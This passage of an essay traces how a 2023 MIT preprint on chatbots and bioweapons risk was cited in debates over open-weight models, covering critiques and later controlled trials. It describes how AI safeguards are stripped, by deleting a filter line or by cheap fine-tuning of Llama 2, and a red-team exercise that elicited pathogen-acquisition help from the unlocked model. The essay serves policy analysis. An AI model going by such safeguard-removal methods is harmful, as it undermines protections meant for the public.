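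Footnotes 193 and 194 cite a report on AI and the life sciences that the Nuclear Threat Initiative was about to publish. Footnote 193 supports the statement that experts disagree about how much AI will add to biological risk. The paper's short passage on biology and chemistry cites that report in six footnotes and the preprint in one, so if a single work shaped the passage, it was the report.

The same passage says it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies "do not yet control for this". This is the main flaw in the evidence, and the MIT study has it, although the paper doesn't name that study in its criticism. The passage also calls the effect of current systems on biological and chemical risk "still limited" and says that significant barriers remain to unfamiliar laboratory work. Markey, Budd's office and Manchin had all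 used the study without any such warning.

The paper was background reading for the summit and did not commit Britain to anything. According to its opening page, it does not represent government policy or the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it.

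## What part did the study play in the argument over open-weight models?

The study also became part of a dispute that the executive order and the summit left open, over whether companies should publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their most capable models. Meta had made the weights of Llama 2 public in July 2023. People who wanted limits on future releases often gave biological weapons as a reason, and several of them cited the preprint. It was a slightly odd source for that argument, because the best-known chatbots used in the class, such as GPT-4, were closed models, and keeping weights private was not among the preprint's three recommendations.

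### The case for restriction

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a long and careful version of the case in September 2023. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that publication is permanent, with "no 'undo' function". A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, fix its flaws and cut off a customer, but it can do none of this once it publishes the weights.

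Their second concern is that users can remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are filters added to a model, and a user could disable the one on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which a user can reverse with a little more training, known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model. The authors estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2, while a user could run it for a few cents per prompt.

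Seger and colleagues accept that open publication has generally made ordinary software safer, because more people find the bugs, but they doubt that the same is true of AI models. A software patch usually fixes the whole problem and reaches users automatically. Flaws in a model are harder to locate and often have no complete fix, and a malicious user has good reason to refuse a safety update that makes the model less useful to them.

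The authors also agree that open publication has been good for AI so far, because it allows outside scrutiny, speeds up research and spreads control beyond a few companies. They conclude that some future models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They say developers should assess the risks first and consider alternatives such as staged release or special access for researchers, and governments should step in when the stakes are high enough.

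None of this reasoning depends on the MIT study. The argument about permanence would also hold if the danger were cyberattacks, which the authors also discuss. But the argument matters only if a model could do something terrible in the wrong hands, and the biology is meant to show that one could.

### How the advocates cited it

Seger and colleagues cite the preprint twice, each time alongside a paper by Jonas Sandbrink, the Oxford researcher who had speculated about Aum Shinrikyo and AI laboratory assistants. They first cite it to support the statement that AI models may "reduce the human expertise required to carry-out dual-use scientific research", including work on dangerous pathogens. They cite it again in their first recommendation, where they say that models too dangerous to publish may include those that can "materially assist development of biological and chemical weapons".

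Both sentences use "may", which makes them more careful than most of the press coverage. Even so, a study with no control group can't support the first one. Oddly, the sentence closest to the study's subject, on non-experts gaining access to known biological weapons, cites only Sandbrink.

The Center for AI Safety described the study less carefully in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The paper cites the study as evidence that chatbots like ChatGPT can synthesise expert knowledge about the deadliest pathogens and give "step-by-step instructions about how a person could create them". It omits the preprint's concession that the chatbots still fell short, though the center's newsletter had mentioned it in June.

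Hendrycks and colleagues also credit the preprint when they recommend that developers find ways to remove biological data from the training of general-purpose models, or remove the biological capabilities afterwards. This is a broader version of the study's most distinctive proposal, which was missing from Biden's order. They also want developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before publishing it, but they don't cite the study for that. In the same chapter, they rely more on Esvelt's 2022 paper on pandemics, including for its estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to make new pathogens.

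### The follow-up experiment

In October 2023, Esvelt, Soice and seven colleagues addressed open weights directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a hackathon at MIT in which 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, each had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and the specialists they consulted thought it would very probably fail to spread.

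The participants put their questions to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one with Meta's safeguards and one with them removed. They had instructions to play a "compulsively forthright bioterrorist" who makes the harmful purpose obvious. The researchers chose this role to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, since even the imperfect safeguards of 2023 would usually catch a request that blatant.

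The safeguarded version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the version whose safeguards had been removed, at a cost of about $200, nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained everything needed, though one came very close, and participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and references. The researchers also checked the gaps themselves and found that the unlocked model could supply each missing piece when asked the right question.

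The study is good evidence for one premise of the case for restriction, that safeguards on published weights are cheap to remove. It is much weaker evidence that removing them matters. Participants could search the web throughout, and no group worked with search alone. The study compared a chatbot that refused with one that didn't, so it measured the effect of the safeguards, not how much a chatbot adds to web search. Gopal and colleagues also didn't report the novices' results separately from those of the graduate students, some of whom presumably knew where to look.

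The authors anticipated part of this objection and wrote that they were not claiming chatbots provide information people can't get elsewhere. They argued instead that chatbots make complex subjects quicker to understand, and that people are more likely to try something that looks feasible. They thought the models available then had arguably not yet reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will."

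The researchers proposed a measure narrower than a ban on open-weight models. Developers who published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would have to carry insurance and would be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever caused it. The researchers took the idea from the rules for nuclear power plants. A developer whose model had no dangerous biological ability would pay little.

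### "Propaganda or Science"

The most detailed attack on this literature appeared within days on the forum LessWrong. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, traces every citation about biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues to check the underlying evidence.

The essay sets two tests. The first is whether a chatbot provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves little when an encyclopedia explains it too. The second is whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting the uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If laboratory work is the main obstacle to making biological weapons, restricting chatbots removes very little of the danger.

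By these standards, 1a3orn found almost no evidence in the citations. Anthropic's statements came closest, because the company had claimed that its models could speed up an attacker who already had internet access. 1a3orn counts this as "more than zero evidence" but objects that nobody outside Anthropic could see the data. Sandbrink's paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether chatbots teach dangerous subjects better than search engines do. That left the MIT preprint, which both Sandbrink and the Center for AI Safety also cited. 1a3orn says it seems to be the most-cited paper on the subject but has no experimental evidence on the point people most often cite it for.

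The criticism of the preprint is correct, but the larger claim, that everything apart from Anthropic's material "ultimately rests on" the MIT class, is overstated. Sandbrink cites the preprint for one of four possible dangers and argues for the other three separately, partly from the history of failed weapons programmes. Seger and colleagues also rely on OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. These sources are thin too, but they don't all depend on the MIT class.

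1a3orn was also unimpressed by the hackathon. The essay reproduces the paragraph in which Gopal and colleagues defend their approach, but replaces the language models with Google search. The paragraph still reads well, yet few people would accept it as a reason to outlaw search engines. 1a3orn also noted a change in the second version of the paper. Gopal and colleagues had given their unlocked model extra training on virology papers, and after critics objected, they added that this had made no appreciable difference, without giving data. 1a3orn argued that, if this was true, developers could publish models with no virology in their training and not worry about somebody adding it later. That doesn't quite follow, since Llama 2 had probably been trained on plenty of virology already.

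The last part of the essay covers grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the preprint's authors worked, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and $77,000 to Sandbrink. 1a3orn suggests that it either sincerely funded experiments that happened to lack control groups or wanted "science" good enough for a footnote in papers by people who had already decided to oppose open models, but allows that the truth may lie somewhere in between.

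### The replies

Several readers pointed out that the policy paper doesn't propose banning existing open models. A footnote reads, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". This is a fair correction to the essay, which describes the paper as "arguing that we should ban powerful open source LLMs". 1a3orn admitted to having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that the paper itself shifts between them. The complaint has some merit, because the paper declines in the same footnote to predict how risky the next generation will be, while an earlier section calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm.

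A more substantial reply was that the weakness of models in 2023 is little evidence about stronger ones later. All of biology is dual-use, so a model that helps to cure cancer will probably help with weapons as well. One of the hackathon's authors compared a chatbot to a cheap domain expert, useful for the routine questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior graduate student, such as how to check whether an experiment had worked. 1a3orn answered that anyone could already put such innocent-sounding questions to a closed model, so keeping weights private would not prevent it. This seems right for ordinary laboratory questions, but it is less persuasive when a closed model would flag the request as dangerous, or when someone wants to ask without a company watching.

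The same co-author, speaking personally, agreed with the main criticism of the method, which was that it lacked a search-only control group, and said that one would have made the work much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but still stood by the forecast about later models.

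Another SecureBio employee said that people who work on biological risk have often been convinced partly by details they think are too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to make a virus. Outsiders therefore see only the weaker part of the case. The employee acknowledged that someone who misreads a secret example has nobody to correct them. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, and should pay its critics to check its work.

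The suspicion about funding was the least convincing criticism. A researcher at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said that the grant-maker hardly ever told the organisation what to study. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, home of the researcher whose work 1a3orn had used to argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle. A shared worry among people who read and cite each other explains the pattern of citations about as well as a plan to pay for them would.

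### The government's answer

Biden's order had asked for a government report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. One commenter on the essay thought it quite possible that the United States would ban open models stronger than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risks.

The debate moved the other way, towards the comparison that 1a3orn had asked for. In December 2023 *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, set out the benefits of open models and called for more attention to their "marginal risks", meaning the danger they add to what already exists. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, used the same standard in the government's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The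 report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor the risks and act on them.

### What controlled tests found

By then researchers had tested whether a chatbot helped more than the internet alone, which neither MIT exercise had done. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published the final results of the experiment that Alstott had declined to discuss in Congress. Small teams playing attackers had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. These results were less alarming than the early ones Casagrande had given senators. However, the experiment used 2023 chatbots and involved no laboratory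 work.

OpenAI published a larger test of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, then graded their written answers on the stages of making a biological threat. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students, who more closely resembled the MIT class. Neither gain was statistically significant.

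In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues judged research on the subject to be young, often speculative and limited in its methods. The MIT study fits that description very closely.

Later models have given novices more help with written plans. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that novices with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. The 2023 preprint had predicted this kind of uplift but could not measure it, though a written plan still has to work in a laboratory.

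Hong and colleagues tested that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, which chatbots had outlined for the MIT students in 2023. About 5% of the novices with AI and nearly 7% of those without it completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant.

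This gives some support to the sceptics of 2023 who said that laboratory skill was the real barrier. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group, though the margin of error included no benefit. The models tested are also now more than a year old.
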